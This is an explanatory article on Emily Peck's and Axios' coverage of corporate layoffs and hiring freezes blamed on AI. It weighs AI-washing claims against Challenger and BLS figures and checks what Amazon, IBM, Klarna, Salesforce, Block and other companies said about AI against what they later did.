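# Emily Peck on corporate layoffs and hiring freezes attributed to AI

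## What Emily Peck's reporting says about AI and job cuts

Emily Peck is a national correspondent at Axios, a US news outlet, where she covers the economy and how public policy changes the way Americans live and work. She joined in 2022 after nearly a decade as an editor and reporter at HuffPost, and before that was an editor at The Wall Street Journal. She also co-hosts the podcast Slate Money. In February 2026, she took back Axios Markets, a newsletter she had co-written until Madison Mills took it over in 2025 (Roush, *Peck returns to Axios Markets newsletter*, 2026).

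In 2025 and 2026, large employers repeatedly tied layoffs or hiring freezes to AI, and Peck's beat includes the question of how to interpret those claims. A hiring freeze is a decision not to fill some or all open jobs, which holds or shrinks a workforce without layoffs. An AI-attributed job cut is one for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. Skeptics call it "AI-washing" when a company names AI as the reason for cuts that have other causes, such as past over-hiring, weak demand or cost pressure. Rogelberg (2026) took up the term for Fortune in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. Axios reported that headline layoffs are poor evidence about AI, but that AI may be part of why companies hire so little.

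Peck certainly wrote one article in that coverage. Axios published it on June 20, 2025, and that day the workplace consultant Brian Elliott (2025) thanked her on the social network Bluesky for interviewing him. Two later articles, from October 31, 2025 and January 25, 2026, contain most of the argument. Peck's authorship of those two is unconfirmed, so they are credited to Axios.

Peck had covered layoffs before AI became a common explanation for them. In Axios (2024), she reported that employers had grown nervous about fired workers posting their dismissals on TikTok. Her June 2025 article, Axios' *Why CEOs are using AI to scare workers* (2025), offered four explanations for executives' warnings to staff about AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had just told employees that the technology would probably shrink the company's corporate workforce. Some executives believe their warnings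 and think their employees are not taking AI seriously enough. Some want to make later layoffs less of a shock, which Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management called an "inoculation effect". Some are talking to Wall Street, which likes companies to follow trends and tends to like layoffs. Others sell AI or have spent heavily on it, and so have a reason to promote its value.

Only the first of these motives requires the executive to expect AI to replace anyone. Executives with the other three would say much the same things whether or not they expected that, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond what chief executives tell their staff.

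### What a large layoff reveals about AI

On October 28, 2025, Amazon announced that it would cut 14,000 white-collar jobs. On an earnings call that Thursday, CEO Andy Jassy said the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He attributed it to culture, saying that a company that grows fast for several years ends up with more people and more layers of management. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) started from this denial.

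The denial is weak evidence on its own. Jassy had reasons to play down AI that week, just as executives sometimes have reasons to play it up. Axios ended the article by noting that he had earlier said AI would let Amazon hire fewer people. The argument relies more on what came next.

Axios first pointed to the technology industry's recent hiring. Companies hired rapidly as the pandemic eased, when software engineers could largely set their own pay, and the correction that began with the layoffs of 2023 was still under way in 2025. Amazon grew from about 650,000 employees at the start of 2019 to around 1.6 million during the pandemic, then began cutting corporate jobs in 2022, with 10,000 layoffs. These headcount figures are only weak evidence that over-hiring explains the October cuts, because most of those 1.6 million people do blue-collar work and the cuts fell on office staff. Jassy's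 remark about layers is more relevant to those cuts.

Peck also reported the reasons employers gave for cutting jobs in 2025. AI was not among the top three through September, according to the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed nearly 300,000 cuts to "DOGE actions", meaning the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, including its knock-on effects on nonprofits and others. They attributed another 208,000 to market and economic conditions, such as tariff uncertainty and inflation. Store and plant closures ranked third. AI's low ranking is stronger evidence that it caused few cuts if companies tended to exaggerate its role, and weaker evidence if they tended to hide it. By August 2026, AI had been the leading stated reason for five months in a row, at about 24% of announced cuts, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026).

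The last step in the argument is about scale, and it depends on the difference between two layoff counts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the monthly Challenger report. The report adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. It misses most layoffs, and the cuts it counts are plans that companies may take months to carry out. The official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a federal agency that surveys employers every month to estimate all layoffs and discharges, announced or not. Those figures don't include any information on AI.

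Employers announced 946,000 job cuts in the first nine months of 2025, according to Challenger figures reported by Fortune (2025), far fewer than the about 1.7 million layoffs the BLS estimated for August alone.

Set against that August figure, Amazon's cut looks small:

14,000 ÷ 1,700,000 ≈ 0.8%

The Amazon cut that set off talk of a job apocalypse was less than 1% of an ordinary month's layoffs. The monthly total also varies by far more than that. It rose from about 1.3 million in 2022, when the labor market was very strong, to 1.7 million in August 2025, a difference of more than 28 cuts the size of Amazon's. The August total was still below the pre-pandemic trend.

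The same arithmetic works for all AI-attributed cuts together. There were 55,000 of them in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5% of announced cuts, as Rogelberg reported. Darling (2026), in *The Tinder-ization of the job market*, thought the alarm over this number "fairly silly" in a country where monthly layoffs regularly exceed 1.5 million. At that pace, eleven months bring at least 16.5 million layoffs, and the AI-attributed ones make up about 0.3%. (This mixes the two kinds of count, so it is a rough guide to magnitude and no more.)

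The calculation is fairly decisive evidence that the cuts employers blamed on AI in 2025 were too few to change the national layoff total much, whether or not AI really caused them. It cannot rule out other cuts in which AI played a part that nobody mentioned.

Nor can it settle what is happening in a single occupation. The 1.7 million includes builders, cooks and shop assistants, whose work current AI systems mostly cannot do, and a heavy loss in one small profession would vanish into a total that size. Amazon's own figures give a sense of how much the choice of denominator matters. Axios put the 10,000 corporate layoffs of 2022 at about 3% of the corporate workforce, which implies roughly 330,000 office staff. If that number has not changed much, the October cut took about 4% of them, against 0.9% of Amazon's employees overall. Darling makes a similar concession: translators face real competition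 from AI and earn less because of it, and one estimate has early-career employment falling in the most AI-exposed industries relative to the least exposed. (An AI-exposed job is one with many tasks that current AI systems can do or speed up, which is not the same as a job that AI replaces.)

Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios, "I'm very skeptical of extracting signal from headline layoff notices." He also said that companies feel heavy pressure to show investors and boards that they are adopting AI. Even if the announcements were large enough to matter, a company under that pressure has a motive to cite AI in its press release when it is cutting jobs for other reasons.

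The job market was still weak, and Axios said so. Four weeks earlier, *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) had attributed weak hiring mainly to economic conditions and government actions, citing Yale researchers who found no discernible disruption from AI in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The October article also sensibly allowed that AI might be driving that month's layoffs, which nobody could check because a government shutdown had stopped the BLS from publishing its jobs reports. A week later, the November 7 edition of Axios Markets (2025), from Mills's time on the newsletter, reported the highest layoffs for any October in more than two decades, but its lead item was a Goldman Sachs finding that AI was so far producing productivity gains rather than layoffs.

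### AI as one reason for slow hiring

Axios' January 2026 article *AI helps explain why companies aren't hiring — or firing* covered hiring freezes, which don't show up in layoff counts. Economists were by then describing a no-hire, no-fire labor market, in which employers hire few people and lay off few. Hiring rates had fallen to levels last seen a decade earlier, when the economy was still emerging from a recession. But firing was also relatively low, and unemployment was 4.4% in December.

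The clearest case in the article is Hubstaff, a software company that has hired nobody for customer support since 2024. Its chief executive, Jared Brown, told Axios that a chatbot now fields all basic support questions, such as password resets and access problems, and can typically handle about 70% of them. AI does seem to have replaced hiring on that team, but Hubstaff was still recruiting for other departments and its total headcount was growing.

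For the wider picture, Axios relied on Elliott, the consultant Peck had interviewed in June. He said a growing company with needs to fill is still hiring, but "likely at around half the rate" of past years, especially in roles like engineering. In customer support, he said, the rate is often close to zero. The "half" figure is the most striking number in the article but also the least well supported, since it is one adviser's impression of the companies he watches. It is hard to say how well it applies to other companies, or how much of the drop is due to AI.

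Elliott does not blame AI for everything. In September 2025, he wrote that tariffs and uncertainty, not automation, were killing the job market. In early 2026, he argued in *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, published in his newsletter Work Forward, that AI had eliminated few jobs in 2025 and that companies mention it to signal efficiency to Wall Street.

The two positions are compatible if companies are acting on what they expect from AI. Axios described companies slowing or pausing recruitment because AI had made them more efficient, or because they thought it might. The Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a regular collection of reports from businesses around the country, had also described some employers as more cautious about hiring, partly because of AI. A survey of 1,006 executives cited in Elliott's newsletter suggests that anticipation is the more common motive. In it, 29% were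 hiring fewer people because of AI they expected in the future, while only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they were already using. If that is right, AI can reduce hiring well before it can do the jobs, and some of those jobs may come back if the technology falls short of expectations.

Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, told CNBC that AI had changed the company's hiring plans "not as much as I thought". He said each job needs fewer people, but AI also speeds up the growth of the business, and the two effects "kind of net out". A few months earlier, Fortune had quoted him on other companies "preemptively holding the line" in the hope of running with smaller workforces. Both remarks can be true, because the net effect depends on whether a company has more business to win. A firm in a flat market may keep the savings.

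Axios named two other large causes of slow hiring. Higher interest rates make it more expensive to borrow and expand, and many employers, especially technology firms, were still adjusting after overhiring in 2021 and early 2022. The article doesn't estimate how much each factor contributes. It opens by calling AI "a big part of the reason", at least anecdotally, but ends by calling it "partly to blame", the weaker claim and the one its evidence supports.

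Later work has also tended to look for AI's effects in hiring. Human resources executives see these effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to a 2026 policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise wrote that the effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

### The case for taking the announcements seriously

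Two of Axios' founders, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, read the same events very differently. In their *Behind the Curtain* column on October 29, 2025, the day after Amazon's announcement, they described how an "AI job apocalypse" might unfold. They saw early signs of mass white-collar job loss in the combination of Amazon's 14,000 cuts, plans by JPMorgan, Walmart and others to slow hiring, and staff cuts at the accounting firm PwC and at Nestlé.

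Their case is strongest as an argument about timing. A layoff count records what employers have already done. If companies mean to run with far fewer people, the intention will show up first in what executives say privately, then in public announcements and unfilled vacancies, and last in the national totals. On that reading, a figure of 0.8% is not reassuring, because the share should be small at the start.

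VandeHei and Allen also had evidence of executives' intentions that was not in the public record. The month before, Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* described VandeHei's private conversations with 20 chief executives from a wide range of companies, all of whom were scaling back their hiring plans because of AI. This answers part of the AI-washing objection, since executives have no shareholders to impress in a private conversation.

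VandeHei and Allen also pointed to where money was going. Mercor, a two-year-old company that pays doctors, lawyers and other professionals to help train AI models, had just reached a valuation of $10 billion, and OpenAI was hiring former investment bankers for similar work. Investors were, in effect, betting that AI would learn to do the work of junior professionals first and senior ones later. Record share prices were not reassuring, because markets can rise when investors expect companies to need fewer workers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had told them that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and Ford's Jim Farley had predicted that half of all white-collar jobs would be lost. VandeHei and Allen accepted that new technology usually adds jobs and wealth in the long run, but they worried about the transition.

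The column is weakest where it relies on the companies' announcements. It said Amazon, JPMorgan and Walmart had all cited AI, but within two days Jassy denied that AI was behind Amazon's cuts. The 20 conversations are better evidence, but they were with journalists who had been warning of a jobs crisis for months, and a reduced "ambition" to hire doesn't establish how many jobs were affected. Amodei sells the technology, so he is among those Elliott called "AI arms merchants" in Peck's June article.

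The two sides agreed more about the facts of autumn 2025 than their headlines suggested. Axios' *And so it begins* (October 28, 2025), whose tone was as alarmed as the column's, acknowledged that AI was still low on the list of reasons for job cuts. Both sides also thought that companies were holding back on hiring. They disagreed about how much an executive's stated plans reveal about what the company will do. The October article, which dealt with the layoffs happening at the time, did not really try to answer that question.

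Neil Irwin, Axios' economics correspondent, wrote in Axios AM (2025), the newsletter that carried the column, that the layoffs might be a tipping point. Hiring was so sluggish, he thought, that a few more layoffs could make a steady labor market considerably worse. He worried less that AI could already replace people than that companies wanted to get as lean as possible in advance. But employers had announced much larger cuts in late 2022 and 2023, and that time unemployment rose by about half a percentage point and then leveled off.

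## What companies said about AI and jobs, and what they did next

Enough time has passed to compare what some executives said about AI with what their companies did next. A forecast that AI will do certain jobs differs from a report that it already does them, and either can concern layoffs, contractors or jobs left unfilled. Of the six companies below, Amazon is the only one Peck is known to have covered on this subject. The accounts of the others come from other reporters, the companies or Axios articles whose authorship is unconfirmed.

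### Amazon

On June 17, 2025, Andy Jassy emailed Amazon employees that he expected the use of AI across the company to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years. He did not say by how much. Day and Soper (2025) reported in *Amazon’s Jassy says AI will reduce company’s corporate ranks* that he also expected "more people doing other types of jobs" and thought it was hard to know the net effect. Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees at the time. Peck covered the warning three days later in her article on why chief executives talk to their staff this way.

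Beth Galetti, who heads human resources at Amazon, announced the 14,000 corporate job cuts on October 28. She told employees that the company was reducing bureaucracy, removing layers and moving resources to its "biggest bets". She called AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the internet" and wrote that it was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be "organised more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership". Computer Weekly's report *Amazon links planned mass layoff to AI* treated this as an explicit statement that AI was a key factor in the layoffs.

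That goes a little further than Galetti did. She argued that AI had raised the pace of competition and that a flatter company could keep up. She did not claim that software was now doing the work of the 14,000 people, but she linked to Jassy's June memo in the same message, so readers could understandably connect the job cuts to the memo.

Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were about culture, not AI. He also said they were "not really financially driven", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*. The three statements don't flatly contradict each other. In June Jassy predicted a smaller workforce, Galetti described the competition, and in October Jassy explained one particular decision. Still, whether the 14,000 jobs count as AI-attributed depends on which executive is quoted.

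Amazon cut about 16,000 more jobs in January 2026. In a message to staff that Amazon (2026) published on its website, Galetti said these cuts were the rest of the same reorganization, which some teams had not finished in October. This time she didn't mention AI. She wrote that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan."

The two rounds together come to a sizable share of the office staff Amazon had in mid-2025:

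30,000 ÷ 350,000 ≈ 8.6%

Amazon kept hiring in some areas, so the net reduction may well be smaller. It also cut 27,000 jobs in early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, and blamed over-hiring during the pandemic when it announced the first 18,000. Amazon could presumably make cuts on that scale without AI again, so the size of the recent rounds is poor evidence that AI caused them.

Amazon made further but smaller cuts in the rest of 2026. In July, it cut an undisclosed number of jobs in its artificial general intelligence division, which builds its large AI models. A spokesperson told Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, that the company was "sharpening our focus". In October, it cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs in the US, India and the UK, mainly in the division that runs its shopping website, according to *Amazon to cut nearly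 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the affected teams included customer service, seller support and retail engineering. Amazon was already using AI tools in customer service by mid-2025, so AI may have contributed to the cuts there, though no one at the company has said so on the record.

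Amazon's latest round of cuts, on December 1, 2026, again affected fewer than 1,000 people, in units that included Kindle, books and human resources (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). About 300 of the jobs were in the stores team (James, 2026, *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*). Spokesperson Brad Glasser attributed the changes to a team structure that would help Amazon "deliver on our priorities". EconoTimes noted that Amazon had not named AI as the direct cause (*Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent*, 2026).

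Jassy predicted that efficiency from AI would shrink Amazon's office workforce. Amazon has since cut about 9% of that workforce, but it has not confirmed that AI efficiency was the cause and has given other reasons nearly every time.

### IBM and Duolingo

IBM's forecast was more specific, and so easier to check. In May 2023, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office roles such as those in human resources. About 26,000 IBM employees worked in jobs without customer contact, and he could see AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years:

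26,000 × 0.30 = 7,800

Many headlines turned this into 7,800 layoffs. Krishna was talking about a hiring freeze.

Two years later, he told the Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees. He said IBM's total employment had still gone up because the savings let the company hire more programmers and salespeople. At an even pace toward 7,800, AI would have replaced about 3,100 jobs by then. The gap is wide, though this comparison may overstate it because human resources is only one part of the back office.

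In November 2025, IBM announced that it would cut a low single-digit percentage of its global workforce, or thousands of people. A few months later, its human resources chief, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026, including for software jobs that people expected AI to take. She had first rewritten the job descriptions so that junior developers would spend less time on routine coding and more with customers. AI seems to have changed the kind of employees IBM wanted more than the number.

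On April 28, 2025, Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, published a memo declaring the company "AI-first". Duolingo would "gradually stop" using contractors for work that AI could handle, and a team would get new positions only if it could not automate more of its work. The e-commerce company Shopify had just introduced a similar test, requiring managers who asked for new staff to explain why AI couldn't do the job.

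After weeks of angry comments from users, von Ahn clarified the memo in May, writing that he did not see AI as replacing Duolingo's employees and that the company was still hiring as fast as before. In August he told the New York Times that he had given too little context and that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee.

Both assurances covered employees. The promise to use fewer contractors stood, and von Ahn gave no figure for how many it would affect. Duolingo had already ended about 10% of its contractor relationships around the start of 2024, partly because AI could produce and translate lesson content. A company that lets a freelance translator's contract lapse has not laid anyone off, and its headcount stays the same. If AI affects freelancers first, neither a chief executive's assurance about employees nor the official layoff figures will show much of that effect.

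### Klarna and Salesforce

Executives at Klarna and Salesforce went beyond forecasting and said AI was already doing customer support work at their companies.

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments. In December 2023, it froze hiring, citing productivity gains from AI. On February 27, 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that its new AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of all customer service chats. Customers were resolving their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, published the same figures, so its report is not independent confirmation of Klarna's claims.

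The announcement did not explain where the number 700 came from, but dividing the chats by the agents gives an idea of the work involved:

2,300,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 3,300 chats per agent per month

That is around 150 each working day, or one about every three minutes. Human agents could reach that rate only if most of the questions were simple or if they answered several customers at once. The assistant probably took over the easy part of the job first.

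The 700 figure was also not a count of people who had lost their jobs. Outside contractors employed most of Klarna's support agents, so Klarna would save mainly on payments to those firms. Klarna had separately laid off roughly 700 of its own staff in 2022, blaming inflation and economic uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024). The more important change for Klarna's own employees was in recruitment, where Fortune (2024) found a gloomy outlook, with engineers the main exception.

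In May 2025, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the quality of its support had suffered. The company began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a person. This reversal applied to a minority of the support work. Klarna kept the assistant, so the change did not prove that the AI experiment had failed, as many commentators claimed. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Its workforce had fallen from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,000, largely because it did not replace people who left.

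Salesforce sells business software, including AI agents that answer customers' questions. In late summer 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, a 44% reduction, "because I need less heads".

Not all of the 4,000 jobs were cut through layoffs. Salesforce explained afterwards that its AI agents had reduced the number of support cases, so it no longer needed to fill every support job that came open. It had also moved "hundreds" of people into sales, professional services and other teams. "Hundreds" implies fewer than 1,000, which leaves at least 3,000 jobs. Most of those must have been lost through dismissals or through people resigning and not being replaced, in proportions the company didn't disclose. Benioff also wanted other companies to buy the product he was describing, which is a reason to be careful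 about how much of the reduction he credited to AI, but less of a reason to doubt the reduction itself.

It's not surprising that customer support keeps coming up, since many of the questions are repetitive, they arrive as text, and a company can immediately measure how many a chatbot resolves. Klarna's two-thirds is close to the 70% of basic questions that Hubstaff's chief executive reported to Axios. Because the companies differ in size and business, their agreement is better evidence than either claim alone. But it covers only one occupation, and Klarna's experience suggests that the remaining third of the work is harder to hand over to AI.

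### Block

On February 26, 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would lay off about 4,000 people, cutting its workforce from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason more directly than Jassy ever had. He wrote that AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams" were already enabling a new way of working, a passage Axios' *Mass layoffs* also quoted. He added that the business was strong, and gross profit had in fact risen 24% year on year to $2.87 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Block's shares rose nearly 18% the next day, Angelo (2026) reported in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*.

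Block's strong results rule out the common explanation that a company in trouble wanted a more flattering story, but over-hiring could still explain some of the cuts, and Dorsey himself named it as part of the reason. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and almost 13,000 at the end of 2023, according to its annual reports. Even after the cuts, it was about 50% larger than before the pandemic. A business that grew that fast could probably have cut many jobs without AI. Within three days, Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described deep cynicism about the AI explanation.

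Dorsey said AI tools already let smaller teams do the work. This is hard to check from outside because he did not say which tasks the tools had taken over or how many of the 4,000 people had been doing them, whereas Klarna and Salesforce at least named a department. Dorsey also predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year and make similar changes.

That year runs until February 2027, but by the summer there was little sign that most companies would follow Block. US employers attributed nearly 113,000 announced job cuts to AI in the first seven months of 2026, according to Challenger figures. That is far more than in 2025, and equal to about 28 cuts the size of Block's, in a country with millions of employers. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, made a similar but more cautious prediction than Dorsey's. He told Angelo that AI had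 improved quickly in the preceding months, and that once a few companies make such cuts, competition may push others to follow. If he is right, Block could be an early case even if Dorsey had the timing wrong.

### More careful wording by August 2026

Few executives copied Dorsey's bluntness for long. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, came close in May 2026, when it cut about 700 jobs while its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described plans to rebuild around small "AI-native" teams. By August, Axios found leaders drawing a line between AI changing how people work and AI replacing them:

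- Kruti Patel Goyal, the chief executive of the online marketplace Etsy, said that its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", but that AI was changing the skills the company needed.
- Jack Conte of Patreon, which lets fans pay artists and writers directly, said he had not cut 20% of staff in the belief that AI could replace humans. He also said AI had "fundamentally transformed" how Patreon operates.
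- At Microsoft, the chief people officer, Amy Coleman, said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company eliminated in July, and then added that it was changing how work gets done.

The similarity is partly deliberate. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had looked for a way to acknowledge both points, and that leaders now had to be specific to avoid seeming like "just one of the many".

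Public opinion gave them a reason. In a CBS News and YouGov poll that August, 61% of US adults expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, and 21% expected more. Andy Challenger, of the firm behind the Challenger report, warned that a company can "taint" its name if people think it is working hard to replace employees with software. When Siemiatkowski boasted in 2024 that Klarna was able to "do much more with less", he could expect to impress investors. Two years later, the same boast would also have reached worried employees and potential recruits.

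Companies' denials are therefore no more reliable than their boasts, although Goyal and Conte may have been right about their own companies. Axios' examples are too few to show how widespread the new caution is. But if more employers adopt Etsy's wording, the Challenger report's count of AI-attributed cuts could fall even as AI takes over more of the work.

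## Whether AI is the real reason for the layoffs

Employers attributed 1,265 announced job cuts to AI in October 2026. In November they attributed 20,992, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The Challenger count rose because a few large employers announced plans, not because AI tools suddenly improved. The count is more informative over longer periods, but even then it measures only how often employers name AI. Whether they are right to do so is harder to establish, partly because "because of AI" can mean several things.

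### How often employers name AI

In the first nine months of 2025, employers attributed 17,375 announced job cuts to AI, less than 2% of the total. Axios was therefore right in its October 31 article that AI was not among the top three reasons. That was out of date within a week, when Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) ranked AI second among the reasons for October, with 31,039 cuts. This was more than half of all the cuts attributed to AI in 2025.

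AI's share of announced cuts then rose from 7% in January 2026 to about 40% in May, according to eWeek's *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026). AI was the most common stated reason every month from March to July. The October 2025 point about AI's low rank no longer holds. Market and economic conditions led in September, October and November, but AI still accounts for about a fifth of the cuts announced in 2026.

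| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 17,375 | 946,000 | 1.8% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 1.2 million | 4.5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

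AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because cuts for other reasons fell. Totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, imply that employers announced about 1,116,000 cuts for other reasons in the first eleven months of 2025 and about 550,000 in the same months of 2026. Government cuts alone fell by 92% after the DOGE cuts subsided. If cuts for other reasons had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 11%. But the number of cuts attributed to AI also rose by 160%, which the fall in other cuts can't explain.

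Most of the employers citing AI earlier in the year were technology companies, but in November the increase came from consumer goods makers and insurers. Procter & Gamble cited AI as one reason for its plan to cut 20% to 30% of jobs in product supply by 2030, *Human Resources Director* reported. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts, a monthly record that exceeded even the November 2008 total, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts.

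### Whether the scale argument survives

AI-attributed cuts have multiplied since Axios set headline layoffs against the monthly national total, so the sum needs doing again. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the total for January to July. Against the August 2025 level of layoffs:

112,713 ÷ 7 ≈ 16,100 a month

16,100 ÷ 1,700,000 ≈ 0.95%

That is roughly 1%. Newer figures make it slightly smaller. Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, reported 1.567 million layoffs and discharges for October 2026, and the quiet months from August to October brought down the monthly average of AI-attributed cuts:

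142,393 ÷ 11 ≈ 12,900 a month

12,900 ÷ 1,567,000 ≈ 0.8%

The share has more than doubled from about 0.3% in 2025. Employers now attribute to AI, on average, nearly as many job cuts each month as Amazon made in its October 2025 round. Nationally, these cuts are still a small share of layoffs. Even in May, the peak month, they equaled only about 2.5% of the number of layoffs in October 2026. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the official layoff rate in October was 1% of employment, near a historic low.

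These percentages are only a rough guide, because the two counts measure different things. Announced cuts can include unfilled positions, according to CME Group's guide to the data, and companies may later drop their plans. Procter & Gamble's plan probably makes up a large part of November's AI figure, since the company is based in Ohio, which accounted for 15,790 of that month's announced cuts. But those jobs will disappear over several years, some of them perhaps through retirement. The official layoff figures, by contrast, include people fired for poor performance and those whose seasonal work ended.

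Planned layoffs that never happen make the percentage too high, while unannounced cuts at small firms and companies' silence about AI make it too low. Still, the true number of AI layoffs would have to be about twelve times the announced number for AI to account for even a tenth of US layoffs.

Layoffs can rise in one industry even when the national figure doesn't show it. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found that layoffs in the US information sector, which includes media and technology companies, had been rising since December 2025, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times (2026). The researchers could not link the rise directly to AI.

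### What "because of AI" can mean

The most literal meaning of an AI layoff is that software already does the work. Customer support at Klarna and Salesforce comes closest to this. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Financial Times that boards were ordering managers to automate "vast swathes of customer service jobs". Companies see customer service as a cost, and it employs a lot of people. To prove this kind of replacement, a company could name the tasks, show that software was handling them before the cuts, and show afterwards that output and quality held up without new hires or outside contractors. Few announcements provide anything close to that evidence. According to Human Resources Director, a plan that cannot specify the work it redesigns "looks a lot like plain cost cutting".

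Other companies cut staff because they expect AI to do the work soon. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, advises reading past the headline to what the company wrote, which is often that it expects AI to cover the work. "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping," he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*. The hope may be reasonable, because a large reorganization can take a year or more, and a company that waits for proof while the tools improve quickly may end up overstaffed and behind its competitors.

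But AI has reduced workforces much less often than companies expected. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to an earlier McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. About a year later, in the 2026 survey, 14% said it had. The two surveys may not have reached the same people, but the gap is large. If companies are cutting jobs because of what they expect from AI, the cuts would probably come before the software is widely used, and some companies would probably have to rehire when it disappoints.

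AI can also lead to layoffs without doing any of the workers' jobs, if a company cuts staff to pay for AI. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI". The design-software company Autodesk said it was redirecting investment toward AI as it cut 1,000 jobs, mostly in sales. In such cases AI is the cause of the layoffs, even if the investment turns out to be a waste. Evidence of this would include accounts that show AI spending rising as payroll falls, and cuts in departments where the company has hardly introduced AI tools.

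Oracle's layoffs show how hard it can be for outsiders to tell these explanations apart. The Financial Times reported that the company has cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 because of increased investment in AI. A strategist who lost her job told the newspaper that managers had pressed staff to use AI, and that "they were using us to train something" that would replace them. The official explanation, spending on AI, could account for some of the cuts, and replacement by AI could account for others. Oracle did not comment.

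The remaining possibility is that the company is AI-washing, meaning it blames AI for layoffs it made for other reasons. If so, its layoffs should look much like those at similar companies that never mentioned AI, and it should have little working AI to show.

### The case for AI-washing

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, made the best-known version of this argument in a briefing on January 7, 2026. It concluded that companies did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, and suspected that some were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Companies would do this to look forward-thinking to investors instead of admitting to weak demand or their own excessive hiring. The firm also noted that employers had attributed 245,000 cuts to market and economic conditions in the first eleven months of 2025, more than four times as many as to AI.

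Oxford Economics' main test was productivity. If machines were replacing people at scale, output per worker should be growing faster, but its growth had recently slowed. This is good evidence against mass replacement in 2025, but it doesn't help much in judging whether particular announcements are honest. The US has roughly 160 million jobs, so if AI had fully replaced all 142,393 people in the 2026 count, output per worker would have risen by less than 0.1%, too little to notice in national statistics. Oxford Economics also accepted that productivity gains from a new technology often take years to appear.

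Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, told Rogelberg why chief executives might attribute layoffs to AI. Companies had struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain policy, she said, and no chief executive wants to announce, "I'm a really bad CEO. I totally mismanaged the macroeconomic situation". She said it is much easier to say that the world is changing and the company must prepare for the future. Gimbel would change her mind about AI's effect on the wider economy if she saw large shifts in the mix of jobs people hold, or longer spells of unemployment for people from AI-exposed jobs.

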